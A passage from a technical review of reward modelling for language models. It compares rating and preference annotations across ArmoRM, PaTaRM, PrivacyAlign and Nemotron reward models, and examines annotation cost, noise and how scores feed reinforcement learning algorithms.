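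The preferences may have added little information about the answers that had both annotations. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another reward model, lists 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs in the Skywork collection. NVIDIA's researchers had the same number of training pairs left after they converted helpfulness ratings into preferences and dropped ties. If these are the same pairs, their preferences contained only part of the information in the ratings, and any new information came from the other attributes and the rest of the collection.

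### ArmoRM's learned weights

Ratings on several attributes leave developers with the problem of combining them into one reward. NVIDIA's researchers chose one fixed set of weights for HelpSteer2. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, instead used preferences to learn weights that change with the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, has three parts:

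1. **A frozen network.** The researchers started from a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from preferences, and did not change its weights.

2. **Nineteen rating outputs.** They fitted these by linear regression to about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets. They rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1, and ignored any attribute that an example's annotators hadn't rated. HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness remained separate outputs, because different judges had used different instructions.

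3. **A gating network.** This small network takes the prompt's vector and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on roughly a million preference pairs.

The final score is the weighted sum of the rating outputs. Suppose one answer helps with a dangerous request and gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal gets 0.2 and 1.0. If the gating network gives safety a weight of 0.9 and helpfulness 0.1, the refusal scores 0.92 and the first answer scores 0.18. With the weights swapped, the refusal scores 0.28 and the first answer scores 0.82.

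Most of the rating outputs rose with length. To correct this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each output, chosen so that the adjusted output had zero correlation with predicted verbosity on UltraFeedback. This removes the overall tendency to favour length, though the score could still favour longer answers to some kinds of prompt and shorter answers to others.

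The preference loss also includes a learned scale factor, which started at 100. This is necessary because a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't produce large gaps. With a factor of 100, a gap of 0.02 means 88% agreement, instead of 50.5% without it.

#### What the preferences can and cannot change

Since the weights are never negative and add up to 1, training on preferences can't push the scores far from the rating scale. But a score of 0.8 may mostly reflect safety on one prompt and code style on another, so comparing answers across prompts is harder than with a single helpfulness rating.

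The model also can't learn a quality from the preferences if none of its 19 outputs measures it. If response A is better than response B because it is funnier, but both have the same predicted rating on every attribute, no set of weights will give A a higher score. The joint loss with a single score doesn't have this limitation, because with that loss the preferences can change the network itself.

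#### How much ArmoRM gained

These are the RewardBench scores of ArmoRM and of the preference model that supplied its network:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original preference model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

ArmoRM also learned from much more data, so the large gain of 5.4 points doesn't measure the effect of adding a second format alone. The additional data included safety labels, ratings of code and 80,000 pairs from a dataset of mathematical solutions, which could explain much of the improvement in Safety and Reasoning. More than a third of the preference pairs came from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, whose preferences were converted from ratings.

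The researchers did not compare their model with a baseline trained on only one annotation format from the same data. They could test whether the ratings helped by training a Bradley-Terry model on the same million pairs, and whether the learned weights helped by giving all 19 outputs equal weight. The second test would take almost no compute because the network stays frozen.

### Reward models that write an assessment first

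A *generative reward model* writes an assessment of an answer and then gives a verdict. Annotators supply ratings or preferences but not the ideal assessment, so developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several assessments, a formula grades each one by how well its verdict matches the annotations, and training makes the assessments with higher grades more likely.

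The formula can include both formats. For example, a model could predict a rating for each answer and a preference grade m, and lose a point for every point of error:

−|predicted s_A − s_A| − |predicted s_B − s_B| − |predicted m − m|

For A and B, a verdict of "3, 3, A slightly better" would receive the maximum score, so one number wouldn't have to represent both the ratings and the preference. But developers would still have to decide which prediction to use as the policy's reward. The ratings alone would leave A and B tied, and the preference grade requires a second answer to compare with.

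Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained generative reward models on HelpSteer3 with a reinforcement learning method similar to that of DeepSeek-GRM, an earlier generative reward model. Their attempts with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct failed, so they switched to a 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. The table compares the results with standard reward models trained on the same datasets:

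| Training data | RM-Bench, standard | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, standard | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

The generative models did better in seven of the eight comparisons. They also handled mixed data better, since the standard model trained on all of HelpSteer3 did worse on both tests than the one trained on only the English part. Averaging scores from 32 assessments raised the best generative results to 85.5 on RM-Bench and 78.6 on JudgeBench.

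Some of the advantage could come from the different starting models, because the standard models started from a chat model without the same training in reasoning. The table also can't show whether ratings add anything to preferences, because it doesn't vary the annotation format. According to the researchers, a single written assessment can take more than 100 times as much computation as a standard score, which makes these models impractical for much reinforcement learning.

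### PaTaRM's ratings without human raters

PaTaRM tries to learn to rate answers from preference data. It takes one answer at a time, writes its own criteria for the prompt, and scores the answer against them out of 10. Jian and colleagues designed it this way because ratings are expensive and noisy, while a model that can only compare answers is awkward to use in reinforcement learning.

During training, the model writes several assessments of each answer in a pair. An assessment of the preferred answer earns a reward of 1.2 if its score is above the rejected answer's average score by up to 2 points, and 1.4 if it is above by more. An assessment of the rejected answer earns the same rewards for scoring below the preferred answer's average. For example, if the rejected answer averages 5, assessments that give the preferred answer an 8, a 7 and a 4 earn 1.4, 1.2 and 0.

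Training seems to be more stable when the reward increases with the size of the lead. When the researchers gave a fixed reward of 1.3 for any lead, the 8-billion-parameter model's performance collapsed late in training. They suggest that the fixed reward did not encourage more than a tiny lead, which made the model's rankings fragile.

#### Where the level of the scores comes from

The training reward depends only on differences between scores, so their absolute level must come from the criteria, which describe what each range of scores means, and from a warm-up stage in which the model imitates scored assessments written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. PaTaRM therefore learns from ratings generated by a language model before it learns from preferences.

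These sources don't hold the level in place. Jian and colleagues tracked the average scores during training:

| Model | Preferred answers, start | Preferred answers, end | Rejected answers, start | Rejected answers, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.77 | 6.66 | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| 14 billion parameters | 7.91 | 6.74 | 4.38 | 2.58 |

The researchers use these figures to show that the model doesn't widen the gap by raising scores without limit. But the scores fell for both kinds of answer, and the smaller model's average for preferred answers dropped to 5.91 before recovering somewhat. The model may have scored answers too high at first, but without human ratings we can't tell whether the later scores are better calibrated. Even a few human ratings in the training reward would give the scores a fixed reference.

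#### Comparison with a standard preference model

Jian and colleagues trained standard Bradley-Terry models on the same preference pairs, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley-Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
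| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 81.9 | 73.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, Bradley-Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 | 73.0 |

PaTaRM did 2 to 3 points worse on RewardBench and 8 to 9 points better on RM-Bench. Its RM-Bench scores had a standard deviation of less than half a point across four runs, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage was largest on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style.

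Written reasoning probably explains much of this advantage. Even without further training, Qwen3 beat the Bradley-Terry models on RM-Bench when asked to explain and rate each answer. Jian and colleagues didn't train a version on human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how close PaTaRM comes to a model trained on them, or whether adding them would improve PaTaRM.

PaTaRM's advantage in selecting answers depended on which model wrote them. When Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt, the answers chosen by the smaller PaTaRM won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while those chosen by the matching Bradley-Terry model won 14.7%. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, both models' choices won 59.9%.

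Besides PaTaRM, the researchers used only one reward model in reinforcement learning, Skywork-Reward, which had a different starting model and training set. On InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 84.3 after training with PaTaRM and 78.7 after training with Skywork-Reward. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, the difference was 1.4 points.

In one of the paper's robustness tests, the researchers reversed half of the preferences at random. The Bradley-Terry model fell to chance, while PaTaRM dropped at first and then recovered. Labels reversed half of the time contain no information about which answer is better, so the recovery must have come from abilities the model already had. This is useful protection against bad data, but it isn't evidence that PaTaRM learns more from preferences.

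### PrivacyAlign's combined annotations

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and preferences in a setting where a preference alone could mislead. Its dataset covers AI agents that look through emails, files and customer records, then send messages on a user's behalf. If both of an agent's draft messages reveal private information, a preference identifies the less harmful draft but doesn't show that this draft is also unacceptable.

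For each pair of drafts, annotators marked whether each draft leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task required. They also chose the better draft and explained why. In one example, an aid worker asks for an email listing households that need extra food rations. One draft includes only the names, family sizes and registration numbers. The other adds notes about the children's malnutrition, so the annotator marked it as a leak and preferred the first.

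The dataset has 1,350 pairs and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Annotators agreed about equally often on preferences (78.1%), leaks (78.4%) and omissions (75.8%). But they marked only 16.5% of drafts as omitting something, so most of the agreement on omissions would occur by chance. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.61 for preferences, 0.56 for leaks and 0.12 for omissions.

The omission labels are also partly relative, although they look absolute. Annotators saw the two drafts but not the records the agent had searched, so they judged omissions in each draft largely by what the other draft included.

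#### One reward model for both judgements

The researchers trained a generative reward model that takes the task and both drafts, writes a line of reasoning, labels each draft as leaking or not, and gives a preference score from −2 to 2. Its training reward has two main parts:

- **Preference:** how close the score is to the annotators' average vote. If one person clearly prefers the first draft, another slightly prefers it and a third sees a tie, the target is 1 point in its favour.

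- **Leaks:** how well the two labels match the share of annotators who marked each draft as a leak.

A penalty discourages outputs in the wrong format. The researchers left out the omission labels because there were too few positive ones to learn from.

The table shows accuracy on 200 test pairs before and after training. The preference column counts ties as a third possible verdict.

| Starting model | Preferences, before | Preferences, after | Leaks, before | Leaks, after |
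|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.7% | 77.0% | 44.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 77.0% | 46.1% | 79.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 52.2% | 83.0% | 48.5% | 82.1% |

Training clearly worked, but Tamber and colleagues compare their trained reward models only with untrained ones. They don't report results for models trained only on preferences or only on leak labels, so the results don't show whether learning one judgement improved the other. Removing each part of the training reward in turn would answer this.

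#### Fewer leaks but more omissions

The researchers then used the reward model to train agents. They also tried an untrained judge, which received the human annotations of the two original drafts, including the omission labels and written explanations, whenever it compared new drafts for the same task. The table shows the percentage of test messages that leaked and omitted information:

| Agent | Before training: leaks / omissions | Trained reward model: leaks / omissions | Judge with annotations: leaks / omissions |
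|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0 / 49.4 | 35.1 / 60.1 | 40.8 / 51.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6 / 41.2 | 46.8 / 59.3 | 41.2 / 48.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1 / 53.4 | 27.8 / 62.4 | 28.6 / 51.2 |

The trained reward model reduced leaks by 28 percentage points on average but increased omissions by about 13 points, even though the researchers penalised very short messages. It may have learned to favour cautious drafts because the researchers trained it on leak labels but not omission labels.

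All three agents produced more messages with neither fault when trained with the judge with annotations than with the trained reward model. For the Nemotron agent, the share of these messages was 19.1% before training, 26.1% with the trained reward model and 32.6% with the judge. However, the judge needs human annotations for every training prompt, while the trained reward model can score drafts for new prompts.

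Neither method gives the agent an absolute standard. The agent writes four drafts for each task, and each draft's reward is its preference score minus the average score of the other three. The reward model's leak labels affect its training but don't enter this reward. If all four drafts leak, the least harmful one still earns a positive reward. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each predicted leak would add an absolute standard to the reward, unless the rest of the training procedure cancels the penalty when all four drafts receive the same one.

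## How much the second annotation adds and what it costs

A developer with a fixed budget can collect a second kind of judgement on the same answers, annotate more pairs, or have more people judge each pair. Adding a second judgement is usually the cheapest option, because annotators spend much of their time reading the answers. How much it adds depends on how noisy the ratings and comparisons are and on what the reward model is for. Careful data collection seems to matter more than the choice of annotation format.

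### What each kind of feedback reveals

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* compares kinds of feedback using HelpSteer3, in which several annotators judged each pair and explained their choices. Its researchers asked how much one annotator's vote, score and written comment reveal about which answer the majority preferred. They measured this with *mutual information*:

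I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the majority preference and X is the feedback. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before the feedback, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty after it, both in bits. If each answer wins half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit. If an annotator's vote matches the majority 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the vote provides 0.53 bits of information about Y.

The researchers estimated the remaining uncertainty by training a simple classifier to predict the majority and measuring its loss on held-out data. They first gave it only the vote, then added the score, and then the comment. The vote supplied most of the information, and the score and comment added only a little.

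An invented example shows why a score might add so little. Suppose half the votes are strong and match the majority 99% of the time, and half are slight and match it 81% of the time. The votes match the majority 90% of the time overall, and knowing their strength adds only 0.08 bits to the 0.53 bits that a vote gives on its own.

However, using the majority preference as the target favours votes over ratings. The majority preference doesn't show how good either answer is, so when a rating shows that both are useless, that information isn't counted. Each annotator's vote also helps decide the majority. If three annotators voted at random, each vote would still match the majority 75% of the time and appear to provide 0.19 bits of information about it.

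The "score" also appears to be the strength of the preference, from −3 to 3, not a rating of one answer. Its sign gives the vote, so the vote would have added nothing if the researchers had added the score first. The analysis is therefore weak evidence about whether ratings of single answers are worth collecting.

The researchers stress that the value of feedback depends on the goal. When they predicted the strength of a preference instead of its direction, comments provided 0.89 bits of information beyond the vote, out of a possible 1.58 for a three-step grade. Some of that information may simply repeat the grade, because a comment that calls an answer "slightly better" states it directly.

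### When comparing is more accurate than scoring

Ratings can always be turned into an order, so it might seem that comparisons could never be more informative. But this assumes that the resulting order is as accurate as one that people give directly. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, who either scored items or compared them in pairs. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error. These are the revised results from a longer version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015):

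| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of sounds | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
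| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The tagline and search result tasks have no correct answer, so "error" in those tasks means disagreement between workers. Comparing was more accurate than rating in every task except taglines, which is perhaps the task closest to judging a chatbot's answers.

The times are for the whole task, which makes comparisons look faster than they were. Workers who compared items saw the same ones as workers who scored them, but in pairs, so they apparently made about half as many judgements. For the ten taglines, that would be 50 seconds per comparison and 34 seconds per score.

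Shah and colleagues also analysed how accurately each format recovers the true scores of d items from n judgements. If each rating has an error with standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error per item is

d σ_c² / n

For comparisons, the error is also proportional to d/n, but it depends on the comparison noise σ_o and on how widely the true scores are spread. Collecting more judgements therefore reduces the error at the same rate in both formats. Once there are enough judgements for the theory to apply, project size doesn't change which format is better.

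With true scores between −1 and 1 and a comparison noise of 1, the theorem guarantees that comparisons work better than ratings when the rating noise is above about 100, and that ratings work better when it is below about 0.004. Almost every realistic case lies between these two values, and the theorem doesn't locate the point in that range where the better format changes.

A simpler calculation is more useful. Suppose a developer wants to know how far apart two answers are and can afford 400 judgements, either 200 ratings of each answer or 400 comparisons. The rating noise is 1 point. The table shows the standard error of the estimated gap, assuming normally distributed errors and a known noise level:

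| True gap | Ratings | Comparisons, noise of 1 | Comparisons, noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

When ratings and comparisons are equally noisy, comparisons are better for answers close in quality and ratings are better for answers far apart. At a gap of 2, about 98% of comparisons favour the same answer, so they make the order clear but give little information about the size of the gap. If comparisons are twice as noisy as ratings, ratings are better at every gap.

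Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise in both scores and comparisons on a small sample with known answers before choosing a format. When they combined the judgements of five workers per format, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been almost equally noisy, scores had slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was well within the uncertainty. Open-ended answers have no known scores, so a developer would have to use a substitute, such as how often people give the same judgement when asked again.

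### What a judgement costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a series of reward models and the 40 million preference pairs collected for them, puts the cost of a human preference annotation at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair.

Adding detail to a judgement takes much less time than starting a new one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported a similar increase of 6 to 10% for monetary valuations.

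If rating both answers also adds 10% to the cost of a comparison, a budget for 10,000 plain comparisons pays for about 9,100 pairs with both formats. Having a second person compare each pair would reduce the number to 5,000. The 10% is a guess, though, since neither study measured the cost of ratings. Rating five attributes, as in HelpSteer2, could take longer, and when answers are short, the two tasks share less reading time. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) adds that richer formats demand more mental effort, which annotation time may not reflect.

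The saving also depends on one person giving both judgements in one sitting, which makes the two judgements less independent. Collecting them separately would mean paying someone to read the answers again.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that a language model's label costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as a full human annotation. But adding a second format isn't nearly free with a model, as it can be with people, because a model judge usually has to process the answers again for each query. Rating four answers takes four queries, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve.

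Comparisons can be limited to items that ratings don't separate well. *Introspective X Training* (2026) used a model to judge the quality of training documents, and its separate scores bunched together when all the documents were good. The researchers switched to comparisons in those cases and got a stable ranking with seven comparisons per document, which required the judge to read each document seven times instead of once.

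### More pairs or more people per pair

Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 75% of the time. The majority of three will be right 84% of the time, but the same budget covers only a third as many pairs. For a network that learns general features, one vote on each of three different pairs will usually be more useful than three votes on one pair, because the errors average out across similar pairs and the network sees more variety.

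*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports spreading the budget, although its data are labels of emotions in conversations. On one dataset, the first additional vote on an item reduced the error in predicting the panel's votes by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. Spreading a fixed number of votes across items beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them.

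Extra annotators are more valuable when their disagreement is used to remove unclear pairs. Removing these pairs had a surprisingly large effect in the two-stage experiments. Extra annotators also help identify careless annotators and build a reliable test set.

Developers can use more annotators for some pairs than for others. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three annotators and added two more when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth of them must have needed the extra two.

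Predicting which pairs people will disagree about would be cheaper still, but it is difficult. In the survey's analysis of HelpSteer3, the text of the answers explained 10.4% of the variation in disagreement overall, but only 0.6% within the general questions and 1.5% within code. Annotators disagreed more on the multilingual pairs, so the overall figure may largely come from recognising which answers are not in English.

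### Data quality against format

Differences between datasets are much larger than differences between formats. These are the RewardBench scores behind Wang and colleagues' case for clean data, all from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Training data | Chat Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.6 | 73.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 59.2 | 79.1 |
| HelpSteer | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

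Models trained on the newer HelpSteer dataset scored 20.6 points higher on Chat Hard and 22.7 points higher overall than those trained on the older one, although both datasets use the same rating format. When Wang and colleagues later trained models on matched data, the ratings model beat the best preference-only model by 0.7 points on Chat Hard and 0.3 overall. Ahrabian and colleagues found a larger gap of 15.8 points with a small model, but it was still smaller than the gap between the two HelpSteer datasets.

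The HelpSteer2 team spent heavily on quality, using several annotators per answer instead of one. The team and its vendor also discarded about half of all annotations. But the material being annotated changed too. The first HelpSteer consists mainly of business tasks with long source documents, and a single model wrote its answers. HelpSteer2 has more conversational prompts, and the two answers to each prompt always came from different sources. The 20-point gain therefore combines the effects of better annotation and better material.

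The advantage also shrinks under another training recipe. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a reward model on each of the popular public preference datasets, using converted preferences where necessary, and averaged each model's scores on seven tests. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 63.6, only 1.9 points more than the one trained on the first HelpSteer, which scored 61.7. The model trained on UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's judgements, scored 68.8.

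Dataset size may explain part of this. The recipe makes one pass over the data with 256 pairs per update, so a dataset of 7,000 pairs yields fewer than 30 updates, while UltraFeedback's 340,000 pairs yield more than 1,300. A small, clean dataset may need a training recipe designed for it.

More data isn't enough by itself, however. When the Skywork researchers added 12 million unfiltered pairs to their starting set, their results barely improved. After they filtered and corrected the data, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

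Better tools can improve human labels too. People working without AI assistance matched the project's verified labels on 81% of objective pairs, language models alone on 75%, and language models guided by human-labelled examples of similar pairs on 93%. The people who produced the verified labels could use search engines and language models themselves, which probably favours the method that combines human labels with models.

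The project also includes a plan for spending $50,000 on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 guided model labels at $0.05 each, and automatic filtering of several million pairs at $0.01 each. But the human and model labels would cost $25,000 each, leaving nothing for filtering. Halving the number of model labels would free enough money to filter 1.25 million pairs.

### Choosing what to ask next

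Researchers can also use ratings to decide which comparisons are worth paying for. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 items and split a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item, which puts both on one scale.

When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the researchers chose items at random, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mix. Mixing did better when comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings, accuracy on the best items mattered most, and the researchers used early ratings to choose which items to compare. In one case, mixing raised a correlation weighted towards the best items from about 0.6 to over 0.9. The exact split of the budget hardly mattered as long as each format received at least 10%.

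That result required a very large annotation budget. Half of it would provide 500 ratings per item, whereas each answer in HelpSteer2 has about three. The simulation also allowed comparisons between any two items, while annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. The result therefore applies best when a developer wants to find the best of many candidate answers to one prompt, as in best-of-n sampling.

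Other work offers rules for choosing which feedback to request next. In a preliminary experiment in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), an algorithm that already learns from numerical rewards requests a comparison only when its two best options look close. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes the more general rule of requesting the feedback whose least helpful reply would still reduce the possible error most.

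Most practical methods choose which pairs to annotate rather than which annotation format to use. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports that reward models improve faster when developers collect preferences in small batches and retrain after each one, using the current model to select the next pairs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends different selection methods for small and large budgets.

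A simple way to combine the two formats would be to rate every answer and request a comparison only when two answers have equal ratings. In HelpSteer2, annotators would then compare 27% of pairs. This would capture preferences between equally rated answers but miss the pairs where the ratings differ and annotators have no overall preference.

If a comparison adds 10% to a human annotator's time, skipping it for 73% of pairs saves only about 7% of the total, which is hardly worth the lost information. A model judge that rates both answers and compares them in both orders needs four queries per pair. With the same share of ties, the rule would cut the average to about 2.5.

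## What the combination changes in reinforcement learning

Common reinforcement learning algorithms compare each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, so they don't use the absolute level that ratings provide. They do use the order of the answers and sometimes the size of the gaps between their scores. NVIDIA's two-stage reward model helped produce a strong chat model, but the published comparisons don't show how much of that model's strength came from combining ratings and preferences.

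### What reaches the policy

In REINFORCE, the simplest of the algorithms discussed here, the policy writes an answer, and training makes that answer more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The difference between reward and baseline is the answer's *advantage*. Wang and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt and used the average reward of the other three as each answer's baseline. GRPO, another widely used algorithm, subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

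In the running example, prompt P has two good answers, A and B, and prompt Q has two bad ones, C and D. Suppose the policy writes all four. The table shows what is left of three possible sets of scores:

| Scores for A, B, C, D | After subtracting each prompt's average | After also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1, 0 (fits the ratings only) | 0, 0, 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| 3.2, 2.8, 1, 0 (fits both) | 0.2, −0.2, 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
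| 0.2, −0.2, 5, 4 (fits the preferences only) | 0.2, −0.2, 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

Once the averages are removed, the scores that fit both formats are the same as those that fit only the preferences. Scoring P's answers above Q's doesn't affect the policy, but without the preference for A over B, the policy learns nothing from P.

If a real ratings model happened to score A at 2.99 and B at 3.01, dividing by the spread would turn that chance difference into advantages of −1 and 1, the same as for any real difference between two answers. The division also discards information about importance. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a medical correction worth 100 and a spelling correction worth 0.2 would both produce advantages of 1 and −1.

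When a group has more than two answers, normalization preserves the relative gaps between their scores. If the policy writes a third answer to P that scores 1, the scores of 3.2, 2.8 and 1 become advantages of 0.91, 0.49 and −1.39, so training encourages both good answers. A reward model that had learned only the order might space the scores evenly, giving advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 and no encouragement for B. Ratings can therefore still help the policy by teaching the reward model how far apart the answers to one prompt are.

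PPO instead trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward, and uses the prediction as the baseline. If the reward includes a different arbitrary constant for each prompt, the critic has to learn those constants too. They can make training noisier while the critic's predictions are poor, though they don't change which policy is best.

### The penalty for drifting

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, restate a standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

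π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, so the constant cancels.

The scale of the scores affects the best policy. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer to each prompt, and β is 0.5. With the scores that fit both formats, the best policy writes A 69% of the time on P and C 88% of the time on Q. Doubling every score raises these shares to 83% and 98%, as halving β would.

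A developer who replaces a ratings model with a two-stage model has to tune β again, because the two-stage model's scores cover a much wider range. But tuning β corrects only the overall scale. The policy will still drift too far on any prompts where the reward model exaggerates score gaps, and too little on any where it shrinks them. Ratings could help because they measure gaps on different prompts on the same scale.

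Viano and colleagues also combine the formats without training a reward model. One of their losses is

−log σ(d − k g)

where d is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards in DPO, g is the difference between their ratings, and k sets how much the ratings count. This is the margin loss from *Llama 2* with a rating difference as the margin. Another of their losses adds a squared error between d and g to the usual DPO loss. Both use only the difference between two ratings and ignore their level.

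The researchers prove that accurate rating gaps can speed up learning. The known guarantees for preferences alone include a factor of e^(4R), where R is the highest possible reward, which is about 9 million when R is 4. This factor reflects how little one-sided comparisons reveal about the size of a gap, but it comes from a worst-case bound and doesn't predict how much data a real project needs.

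In experiments with three starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, these two methods had the highest average win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, ahead of DPO, which uses only preferences, and a method that uses only rating gaps. The researchers mention a version of UltraFeedback as a suitable source of ratings, but its preferences come from converting those ratings. On data like that, the advantage over DPO shows that keeping the size of the gap is useful, but it doesn't show whether asking annotators for a second judgement would help.

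### Where the level still matters

The absolute level of the scores matters when a developer uses them for something other than comparing responses. Wang and colleagues recommend regression reward models for filtering training data, where a fixed cut-off is useful, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning, where only the comparison between responses matters.

The effect of adding another reward depends on the scale of the original one. NVIDIA trained its language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with a reward based on helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, and added a length adjustment to encourage shorter answers. The shortest reasoning in a group earned 0.5 points more than the longest, and so did the shortest final answer. Together, the two adjustments could offset one point of helpfulness. The same adjustment would outweigh the difference between ArmoRM's scores for two answers, which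 is typically less than 0.1, but would have little effect with a reward model whose scores differ by 10.

The developers also gave up to two bonuses of 0.5 to the shortest answers, but only if their quality reached the 80th percentile of the group. If all 16 answers to a prompt are bad, a short one can still earn the bonus for being among the least bad. Requiring a helpfulness of at least 4 would prevent this, but such a rule needs ratings.

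### Using preferences to break ties

The reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano learned from both ratings and preferences. It reads two answers, reasons about them, then predicts a helpfulness score for each answer and a ranking from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). During training, it lost one point for every point of error in any of the three predictions.

For reinforcement learning, the developers used the ranking only when the two helpfulness scores were equal. In those cases, they added 3.5 minus the ranking to the first answer's score and subtracted the same amount from the second's. For example, if both answers score 3 and the ranking is 3, meaning the first is slightly better, their scores become 3.5 and 2.5.

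This rule orders answers that ratings alone would leave tied, but it treats the two formats inconsistently. A slight preference between equally rated answers creates a gap of 1 point, as large as the gap between a 4 and a 3. If the ranking is 1, the gap is 5 points, which is wider than the whole rating scale. When the scores differ by even one point, the ranking has no effect, even if it strongly favors the lower-scored answer.

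The developers arranged the 16 answers to a prompt in a circle, compared each with its two neighbours, and averaged each answer's two scores. This took 16 comparisons, while comparing every pair would have taken 120. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model that used the same kind of reward model but compared every pair. Neither project reports a policy trained with only the ratings or only the rankings, so they show that the combination is practical but don't measure what it adds.

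### The policies trained on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues used their two-stage reward model, with extrapolated weights, to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO and with REINFORCE. They also trained the Llama model with DPO, which uses the graded preferences directly instead of a reward model. The AlpacaEval scores below include a correction for length, but the Arena-Hard scores don't.

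| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
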